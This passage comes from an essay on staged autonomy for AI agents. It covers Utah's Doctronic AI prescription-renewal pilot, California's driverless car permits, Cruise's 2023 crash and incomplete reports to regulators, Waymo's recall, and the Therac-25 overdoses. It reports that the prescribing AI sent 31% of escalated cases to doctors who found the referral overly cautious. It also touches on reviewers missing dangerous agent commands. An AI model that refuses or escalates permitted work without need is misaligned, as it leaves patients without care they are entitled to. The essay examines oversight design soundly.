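2. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service with records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
3. The AI asks the patient whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.
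4. The AI either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point.
5. The prescription goes to a pharmacy with a label showing that it came from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it back to a Doctronic doctor.

In the first phase, a doctor also has to approve the renewal before the last step. Early coverage sometimes missed this. Two days after the announcement, Nolan (2026) reported in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required".

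### The three phases

The signed text, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out how the doctors' role shrinks:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has made it |
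| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a separate analysis of escalated cases every quarter |

Some news reports describe the doctors' reviews differently from the agreement. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that doctors will review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and Drug Topics (2026) gives a total of 250 requests, but the agreement counts patients, across all drugs. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample in phase two. Under the agreement, doctors review every decision for all 1,000 patients in that phase, and sampling begins only in phase three.

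The drug list has nine classes, so reviewing 250 cases in each would mean 2,250 reviews before the AI could work alone across the whole list. The state instead counts 250 patients across all 192 drugs, which is about 1.3 patients per drug if each patient renews one prescription. The AI could therefore reach phase two without having handled any requests for some of the drugs it may renew.

The agreement also sets no minimum for the rates Doctronic must report: how often the AI approves requests, how often doctors agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy successfully. In April 2026, the state added a requirement that Doctronic demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can start, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state didn't define the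 term. Even 250 error-free cases would be compatible with an error rate of about 1%.

Utah has since set numerical thresholds in its agreement with another company, Legion Health. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

Phase two gives the AI much more authority than the word "review" suggests, because doctors review prescriptions only after the AI has issued them. The state's letter calls for this review "soon after" but sets no deadline. A doctor who finds a mistake within an hour may be able to cancel the prescription before the patient collects it, but one who finds it a week later can only tell the patient to stop taking the drug.

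The agreement also doesn't specify any result that would automatically send the AI back to phase one. The state can, however, require extra safeguards or end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations. TechTarget reports that they wanted more information, such as lab results, in the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all the cases where the AI had recommended it.

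The results came as percentages, with no number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. For every 1,000 requests, they would work out roughly like this:

| What the AI did | What the doctors concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
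| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor approved without more information | 22 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor found this overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with the AI's decision in about 85% of cases. An AI that approved every request would have agreed with the first doctor only about 74% of the time, assuming the doctors would have renewed the 87 prescriptions in the last row.

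The 97% figure is biased upward because a second doctor saw a recommended renewal only if the first had not approved it. The second opinion could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement, but never the reverse. A second doctor might have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first approved. If two doctors each independently approved 91% of renewals, at least one would approve about 99%, but both would approve only about 83%. A fairer test would also send a random sample of the approved renewals for a second opinion.

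Neither figure would meet the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, although the two companies' patients and drugs may differ too much for a direct comparison.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They may have been scrupulous, but Doctronic needs good results to reach phase two. The state has since started an independent review.

The doctors thought the AI had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. In its data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), the state calls overcaution appropriate for a new system and says it isn't "rushing" to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the earlier results will have come from a more cautious version than the one that enters the next phase.

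### Agreement with doctors as a measure of safety

A high rate of agreement shows that the AI usually decides as a doctor would with the same information. But the AI collects much of that information. If it fails to ask about something important and the patient doesn't mention it, the AI and the doctor can make the same mistake, and the case will still count as a success.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes several ways this could happen. It compares Surescripts, which shows what a patient has collected from pharmacies, with a full health record. A full record might show a recent pregnancy, new kidney disease or a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for a patient taking certain antidepressants. It might also show that a hospital stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data.

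Doctors may also defer to the AI. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, warned Utah's medical board about this "automation bias" in a letter in June. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Doctors probably do better, because they have medical training and could lose their licences, but an agreement rate doesn't measure how much better. Doctronic could find out by having doctors decide before they see the AI's decision, and by including invented cases with a known danger in their queue.

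A single percentage also gives every disagreement the same weight. An AI that handled 1,000 requests, approved five that would cause serious bleeding and matched a careful doctor on the rest would score 99.5%. An AI that handled the same number and made no mistakes except asking for unnecessary tests before renewing 90 prescriptions for harmless allergy pills would score 91%, but it would be much safer.

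Utah deals with part of this problem by having Doctronic rate the medical risk of each disagreement. About three months into the pilot, no reported case was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But these ratings can't reveal cases where the AI and the doctor were both wrong.

Doctors don't always agree with each other either. *Healthcare AI*, a presentation by the State of Utah to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This suggests that 100% agreement is an unrealistic target, but it doesn't show that the AI makes the same kinds of mistakes as a doctor. A blind spot in the AI could affect every patient with the same condition, rather than just one doctor's patients.

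Patients' health would be a better measure. Researchers could compare hospital visits, side effects and missed doses among Doctronic's patients with those of similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns about, and a patient who ends up in hospital may not think to tell the company.

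Doctronic's evidence before the launch also consisted largely of agreement rates. Both founders helped write a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Those results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days.

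### The medical board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects and new drug interactions. They added that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

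The state refused the next day. It replied that a doctor was approving every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggested changes. It also pointed out that the board's role is advisory and invited the members to examine the data.

This is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but not to the board's wider objection. If every refill needs a doctor's judgement, good results in phase one can't justify phase three, when doctors will look at no more than a tenth of renewals. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. It also wants evaluators to check whether the AI misses significant problems or serves some groups of patients worse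 than others.

The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

### Missing health records and riskier drugs

Critics also objected that the AI isn't required to see a patient's full health record. In its May memorandum, the state considered requiring either the record or a free video appointment before any renewal. It decided instead that Doctronic should recommend these and note the reason if a patient declines both.

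The office argued that ordinary renewals often happen with little information too. Covering doctors work through queues of requests without examining each one closely, and a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. A strict rule would also exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

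But the office conceded that these comparisons are imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. A full record is also most useful for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's AI deals with.

The decision relied heavily on the claim that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, which names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. The memorandum also proposes requiring current lab results for three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. These last four drugs were on the list when the pilot began.

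The office also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and having the AI ask about bleeding before every renewal of the three anti-clotting drugs. A doctor would take over if the patient reported any warning sign. The state later told the board that it had removed one drug, presumably flecainide, and clarified the process for others. These changes reduced the AI's authority over specific drugs based on the harm a mistake could do, without waiting for a patient to be hurt.

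### Independent evaluation and liability

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford University, viewed the pilot more favourably than the medical board did. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, a summary of her March 2026 commentary, she credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards and argued that it deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". But she criticised the limited evidence on the AI's performance and the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. Another summary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), reports that she also saw no plan to publish Doctronic's own findings.

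The state has since met much of this criticism by publishing early results and starting a third-party evaluation, which will also check the data Doctronic reported. If the evaluators can only recheck the conversations and the doctors' decisions, they may find errors in the agreement rate but miss harm that happened later.

Mello's other concern was Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a refill, the cap would have been tiny. In May, the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about AI renewals, and it later reported that the terms had been updated to clarify liability.

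Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello says courts haven't yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. Insurance could pay an injured patient, but the patient may still have to prove that someone was at fault.

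### Access and adherence

The main argument for the pilot is that running out of medicine harms people. The state cites estimates that link not taking medication as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable costs. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctronic argues in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* that the right comparison is with patients who go without medication because they can't get a timely renewal.

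That comparison is fair for patients who would otherwise stop taking, say, a blood pressure drug, since they may be better off with a slightly worse reviewer than with none. Patients who would otherwise have seen their own doctor may be worse off. Nobody yet knows how many of Doctronic's users are in each group, and the state acknowledges that the people who choose the service may not be typical.

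The figure of 125,000 deaths also overstates what faster renewals could prevent, because people stop taking medicine for many reasons. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes patients who can't afford the drug. According to Drug Topics, the service also may not suit people without internet access, and many patients find out that they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them.

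Mello notes that doctors also use an expiring prescription to bring a patient in and check for other problems. The agreement partly protects these visits by limiting how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician in person or by video.

About three months into the pilot, the state had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support in several languages. It planned to measure most benefits in later phases, once it knew more about safety. This protects patients, but the state may have to decide on phase two without knowing how much good the AI does.

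### The pilot in late 2026

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the partnership, according to the latest clear report of its status, from Fierce Healthcare. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the service by then or the state had kept full review in place longer than the agreement required. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on October 9. The original 12 months ended later that month, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

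Utah has given other AI systems permissions that Doctronic's doesn't have. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the state added three pilots in October, covering refills, first prescriptions for acne, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, also has three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). All three pilots could eventually provide care without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). A first prescription is harder to judge than a renewal because the AI has no record of how the patient responds to the drug.

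## Driverless car permits in California

California sets its stages for driverless cars in regulations that bind every manufacturer, whereas Utah wrote its stages into agreements with individual companies. California's regulations are probably the most developed legal system of staged access for any AI agent. The agent here is the car's driving software, which controls the steering, brakes and motor.

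California passed its first law on autonomous vehicles in 2012. On April 28, 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules that require more evidence from manufacturers, allow heavy driverless trucks and let the DMV restrict a company's cars without taking them all off the road.

### Three permits in a fixed order

A manufacturer first tests with a trained driver behind the wheel, then with nobody in the driver's seat, and only then applies to run a commercial service. Each stage needs its own permit:

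| Stage | Who is in the driver's seat | Miles a light vehicle needs first | Miles a heavy truck needs first | Can the company charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | None on public roads | None on public roads | No |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a test driver | 500,000 with a test driver | No |
| Driverless commercial service | Nobody | Another 50,000 without a driver | Another 500,000 without a driver | Yes |

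These figures come from the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Before the first stage, the manufacturer must test its vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the roads it plans to use. A truck maker may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles outside California. Vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles at each stage. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate California Public Utilities Commission requirements.

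The rules count the whole fleet's miles, so 50 cars driving 100 miles a day would complete the required 50,000 test miles in ten days. A typical American motorist takes about four years to drive that far. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, says that California will be the only state to require a specific number of test miles, and cites research suggesting that proving safety would take hundreds of millions of miles.

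The rules also set no maximum number of crashes or failures over those miles. The company reports what happened, and the DMV judges whether the record is good enough. The mileage requirement therefore ensures some experience on real roads, but not a level of performance. Utah's agreement with Legion Health is stricter in this respect because it requires the AI to agree with doctors at a stated rate.

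The mileage requirement is still useful. A company must collect the miles throughout its planned operating conditions, so it can't qualify for downtown San Francisco at night with miles driven in a quiet suburb at noon. In the first stage, a person in the car can take over when the software makes a mistake, and the DMV gets data before the company removes that person.

### The safety case and its 14 areas

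Every application for a permit must also include a description of the manufacturer's safety case. The safety case has to show that the driving system creates no "unreasonable risk" of crashes, deaths or injuries, or of making an injury worse. It has to cover 14 areas:

| Subject | Areas the safety case must cover |
|---|---|
| The vehicle and its job | Intended use; operating conditions; system design; how the driving system fits into the vehicle |
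| Testing and management | Validation and verification testing; the company's system for managing safety risks |
| People | Communication between the vehicle and people; remote operations; encounters with police, firefighters and paramedics; misuse |
| Running the fleet | Operations and maintenance; cybersecurity |
| When something goes wrong | Incident response and analysis; what the company does after a crash, including data collection |

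Four of these areas (operating conditions, remote operations, emergency workers and misuse) apply only once the company wants to remove the driver or start a commercial service.

The evidence also has to address two kinds of failure. "Functional safety" covers faults, such as a sensor that stops working. "Safety of the intended function" covers a car that has no fault but still does something dangerous because its designers didn't foresee the situation. The second kind is often harder to find in software that learns from data.

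California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules and answers comments on earlier drafts, says that a manufacturer has to describe how its evidence supports its argument but doesn't have to submit all of the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous. The DMV acknowledges that no single safety standard exists for driverless systems and lets companies choose their methods, as long as they say which ones they used. It can ask for more information and consult outside experts.

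This is a big change from federal practice. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety nationally, has only encouraged companies to publish safety assessments. According to the law firm Covington, manufacturers have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products, which NHTSA neither approves nor comments on.

Other countries are also adopting safety cases. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which is built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Shoosmiths says the regulation requires simulation, controlled tests and real-world data. Simulation can test a system thousands of times on a rare emergency that a test fleet might never encounter.

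### The undefined standard of "unreasonable risk"

The DMV must be satisfied that the driving system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk before it approves a commercial service. The earlier standard was whether the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". The new wording is more realistic, since no car is perfectly safe, but Covington points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable".

The DMV could compare a driverless car with the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk or tired, or with a careful and sober one. It could also ask whether the company had fixed every serious problem it knew about, however its cars compared with people. A car that crashed 20% less often than the average driver might still crash more often than a careful, sober one, and its company might have left a serious known problem unfixed.

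An undefined standard lets the DMV respond to dangers nobody listed in advance. But applicants can't know exactly what they need to show, and if the DMV approves one company and refuses another, outsiders can't easily tell whether it applied the same standard to both. Outsiders have the same difficulty with OpenAI's "holistic judgment".

The DMV can act immediately when there is an "imminent hazard". The rules define this as a substantial likelihood that someone will suffer a severe injury, or that a severe injury will get worse, if the DMV waits for an investigation to finish.

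### Changes that need new approval

A permit covers particular vehicles under particular operating conditions. A manufacturer that already has a driverless permit must apply again before it does any of seven things:

- changes the level of automation, for instance from a car that needs a person ready to take over to one that doesn't
- uses a different type of road
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour
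- enters a new geographic area
- changes the days or hours of operation
- removes a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
- adds a different make or model of vehicle.

Each application requires another 25,000 test miles for light vehicles or 250,000 for heavy trucks, along with an updated safety case. The extra testing makes sense because driving well on city streets at 30 miles per hour doesn't show that a car can join a freeway at 65.

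Updating the driving software doesn't by itself require new test miles, though manufacturers have to tell the DMV which version each test vehicle runs. A company that wants to run its service until midnight instead of 10 p.m. needs 25,000 more test miles, but it may need none after retraining the software that decides when to brake.

The DMV would have trouble closing this gap without slowing down safety fixes, because driverless car companies update their software often. But while the gap remains, a company's past miles may not show how well its current software drives, just as Anthropic's tests of its command reviewer may not apply to a new Claude model. As a compromise, the DMV could require companies to rerun a fixed set of simulated emergencies on each major version before release.

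### Reports after approval

Companies report to the DMV monthly during testing and quarterly for commercial services. The reports cover miles driven and "immobilizations", in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The company must say how long the vehicle was stuck and whether it blocked an ambulance or stood on a railway line. During testing, it also reports hard braking on faster roads. Companies report crashes on NHTSA's timetable.

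The DMV dropped its "disengagement" reports, which counted every time a car left autonomous mode, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. The reports gave companies a reason to discourage cautious drivers from intervening. A company now reports a takeover during testing only if it followed a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. It must report the malfunction even if a simulation suggests nothing bad would have happened.

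The DMV says the new measure focuses on failures that matter for safety, and manufacturers had asked for it. But it leaves more to the company's judgement. If a test driver brakes because the car seems slow to notice a cyclist, the company has to decide whether the system malfunctioned or the driver was just being careful.

Since July 1, 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. These notices give the DMV evidence that originates with the police rather than the manufacturer.

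### Restrictions as partial demotion

A regulator that can only cancel a permit may hesitate to act on a moderate problem. The new rules therefore let the DMV limit how many cars drive in an area, or where, when and in what weather they drive. The DMV can also require a test driver or support worker in the car, which largely returns a driverless service to the first stage. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also mentions speed limits. The regulations don't list speed limits, but they allow restrictions beyond those they list.

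Suppose a fleet drives a fifth of its miles at night, when half of its dangerous incidents happen. If the DMV stopped the cars at night, it would halve the incidents and leave 80% of the service running. Cancelling the permit would prevent the other half too, but passengers would go back to other cars, which also crash.

The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before it suspends a testing permit and 30 days' before it suspends or restricts a commercial one. It can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. To get a restriction lifted, the company has to submit data on how it fixed the problem.

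Emergency officials can impose a much shorter restriction. If a building is on fire, they can send a message marking out the surrounding streets, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

### Cruise's collision in October 2023

The DMV's best-known demotion came under the older rules. Cruise, the driverless car unit of General Motors (GM), was running robotaxis in San Francisco when one of them injured a pedestrian on October 2, 2023. The DMV's account, in a document on the website of the utilities commission, the CPUC, and a statement from Cruise quoted by TipRanks describe what happened:

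1. A human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car.
2. The car braked hard, but it hit her and ran over her before it stopped.
3. The software classified the collision as a side impact when it had in fact hit her with the front of the car.
4. The car then tried to pull over. It drove about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour with the woman underneath.

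The car's driving failure was pulling over with a person underneath it. Cruise says its car could not have avoided the first impact, which the other driver had caused. But a driver who has just run someone over should know not to move the car, and Cruise's software didn't detect the person, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

Pulling over is normally a safety measure, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The current rules call for manufacturers to describe how a car would move out of traffic if its driving system failed. Cruise's car pulled over in a situation where doing so was dangerous. A remote assistant had almost no chance to intervene, since a car moving at 7 miles per hour covers 20 feet in about two seconds.

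### What Cruise told regulators

The reporting failure began the next day. Cruise had video of the dragging, but it gave regulators and the media incomplete accounts:

| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| DMV and Highway Patrol, October 3 | A video and a written summary | The summary left out the dragging, and nobody mentioned it aloud |
| CPUC, October 3 | That the car stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance | The pullover, the dragging and any video |
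| NHTSA, in a written report | A description of the crash | The pullover and the dragging |
| News media | Part of the video | The dragging |

The DMV and Cruise disagree about the first meeting. According to Vice, the DMV says Cruise didn't show it the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise had played or tried to play all 45 seconds. Fortune (2024) reports that connection problems interrupted some showings to officials, and that Cruise preferred to let the "video speak for itself".

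Showing officials the video would have been a poor way to report a serious injury even if it had played perfectly in full, because they could easily miss the most important part of a 45-second clip split into nine panes. Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's fixation on correcting early news reports that its car, rather than the human driver, had caused the collision.

The firm interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in the October 3 briefings, according to Cruise. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. He also notes that a later report from Cruise to NHTSA did mention the dragging.

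In November 2024, Cruise admitted to the crime of providing a false written record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The admission doesn't directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, which concerned the spoken briefings, but it makes an innocent explanation of the whole episode much harder to accept.

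### The suspension and its consequences

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, 2023, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise then halted its operations. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" by senior leaders and employees, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

Cruise later paid $112,500 to settle with the CPUC and a $500,000 criminal fine. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the fine was part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors delay pursuing a charge while the company meets their conditions. These payments were small for a GM subsidiary, and losing access to the road mattered far more. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

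Cruise's incomplete account also delayed the loss of its driverless permit, which it kept for 22 days after the collision. On October 11, the DMV was still looking for a longer version of the video, according to a statement filed with CPUC (2023). If Cruise had described the dragging on October 3, the DMV could have stopped the cars, or required drivers in them, nearly three weeks earlier.

A company can fix a driving failure with new software and show the result in tests. Dishonest reporting is harder to fix because the DMV gets most of its evidence from manufacturers, including mileage, failures and the safety case. Once a company has hidden one serious incident, the DMV has reason to doubt that its other reports are complete.

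Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can suspend a commercial permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. It can also demand video of any incident. But the required crash recorder only has to keep sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. The most important part of the Cruise incident, the dragging of the pedestrian, happened after the collision, so a recorder that kept only the required data could have missed it.

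### Waymo's record and a recall over school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, provides the best test of what a long record can show. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the company's researchers compared the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a driver up to January 2025 with human driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They adjusted the comparison for where in each city Waymo's cars drove.

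Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's fleet has driven far more since then, so these figures apply to older software.

The study is much better evidence than 50,000 miles without a disaster, although Waymo's own staff wrote it and serious injuries are so rare that their estimated rate has a wide margin of error. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver in a new car. If "unreasonable risk" means more risk than ordinary traffic, the record is strong evidence that Waymo meets the standard. But Waymo could collect most of this evidence only after regulators had let its cars drive with no one behind the wheel.

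Even a record this long can fail to reveal a specific flaw. In December 2025, Waymo filed a software recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles because its cars could drive past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by late November. The district reported that some happened after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem.

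By then Waymo had driven more than 100 million driverless miles, 2,000 times what California requires before a commercial service. Even that many miles can include few encounters with stopped school buses, and most cars that pass one illegally don't hit a child. The flaw therefore barely affected the crash rate, even though it could have killed a child. Testers could have learned more about this problem from 100 staged encounters with a stopped bus than from another million ordinary miles.

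California's rules let the DMV immediately suspend vehicles with an open recall of their driving system, but only those vehicles. If a company updates its whole fleet remotely before it files the recall, as software companies often can, the DMV may have few vehicles left to suspend, even if the update doesn't work.

### Objections from manufacturers

Manufacturers objected that the required safety case was too broad because it went beyond industry definitions, such as the one in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Covington reports that the DMV rejected this objection. In response to other comments, the DMV clarified that companies need not submit all of their evidence and removed wording that implied a safety case could ever be complete. It also dropped a plan to make truck companies list every route and local road they would use, which the companies said would burden them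 as they grew.

Companies also worry about delay. Covington warns that they may need to allow time for regulatory approval whenever they make one of the seven changes. A large fleet can drive 25,000 miles in a few days, so updating the safety case and getting it through the DMV's review will probably take longer than the driving. A start-up with five cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 50 days just to drive that distance. The DMV kept the two-year term for testing permits, as commenters had asked, and restarts it whenever it approves a change to a driverless testing permit.

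If Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers in a new city, every month of delay means more injuries, because people will drive trips that the cars could have made. But a company can't assume that its cars will be safer there, and the extra miles are one way to check.

Manufacturers' third objection was that outside experts might pass confidential information to competitors, since a safety case can reveal how a company designs and tests its software. The DMV replied that its contracts with experts would require confidentiality. Companies must also submit a second version of the safety case with trade secrets blacked out, which the DMV may have to release to the public. The redactions protect the companies, but outsiders may see the argument for safety without the details they would need to challenge it.

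Some companies welcomed the rules. Daniel Goff of Kodiak AI, which develops driverless trucks, told CCJ that the rules allow innovation to proceed while "ensuring strong state oversight is in place" (*California sets rules for driverless trucking*). Truck makers had the most to gain, because California had previously banned driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more.

### The Teamsters and federal law

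The California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have vowed legal action against the rules, according to Covington. The union has campaigned for years for a law requiring a trained person in every heavy driverless truck. The legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

The DMV dealt with some of the safety concerns about trucks by requiring ten times the test mileage and excluding certain loads, such as hazardous materials and bulk liquids. It also kept heavy trucks off most local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, citing homes and school zones. These measures don't address the union's concern about jobs. More testing can't address it either, because a truck that drives perfectly replaces a driver more completely than one that still needs help.

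Congress could also overrule parts of the system. The SELF-DRIVE Act, a federal bill pending when the DMV adopted the rules, would have stopped states from restricting driverless systems in interstate commerce if the manufacturer had developed a safety case. In California, a safety case is only one of several conditions, and officials review it before a car can move to the next stage. Under the bill, a manufacturer with a safety case might be able to avoid California's mileage requirements.

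## Robots and safety interlocks

California's permits depend on how well a car's software drives, but factory engineers usually assume that any control software will sometimes give a dangerous command, so they install interlocks to stop the machine when it does. In a well-known case, the manufacturer of the Therac-25, a Canadian radiation machine for treating cancer, relied on software instead.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

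The Therac-25 gave six known patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and several died. The most thorough account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the manufacturer developed the software is incomplete.

The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, which absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the strong beam came on, the beam hit the patient directly.

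On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. The manufacturer, AECL, left some of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the machine's settings. Leveson and Turner traced the accidents they could explain to two programming errors:

- In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. If the operator finished editing within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software missed the change. One patient was due to receive 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose, and got an estimated 16,500 to 25,000.
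- In Yakima, Washington, the software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a certain counter stood at zero. The counter could only go up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator who pressed a button at that moment got the beam with no check.

In Tyler, the screen showed only "Malfunction 54", and the operator pressed a key to continue. Operators were used to doing this. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 minor dose errors on some days, nearly all of them harmless.

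### Why the earlier machines' record was poor evidence

The Therac-20 had a good safety record, even though it also contained the software error behind the Tyler deaths. *The Therac-25 Incidents* explains that the machine's hardware interlocks limited the consequences. At the University of Chicago, new students who edited treatments in unusual ways blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers on a Therac-20, sometimes three times a week. Nobody was hurt, and until the Tyler accidents nobody connected the blown fuses with a dangerous software fault.

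The Therac-20's safety record reflected its software and interlocks working together. If the software requested a dangerous beam once in 10,000 treatments, and the interlocks failed to block one in 10,000 of those requests, patients would receive one overdose per 100 million treatments. Without the interlocks, they would receive one per 10,000 with the same software.

The old machines could have provided useful evidence if AECL had counted each blown fuse as a software failure. A company running AI agents can collect similar evidence by recording every action that an interlock blocks. An agent that has caused no damage but that interlocks have blocked 500 times isn't ready to work without them.

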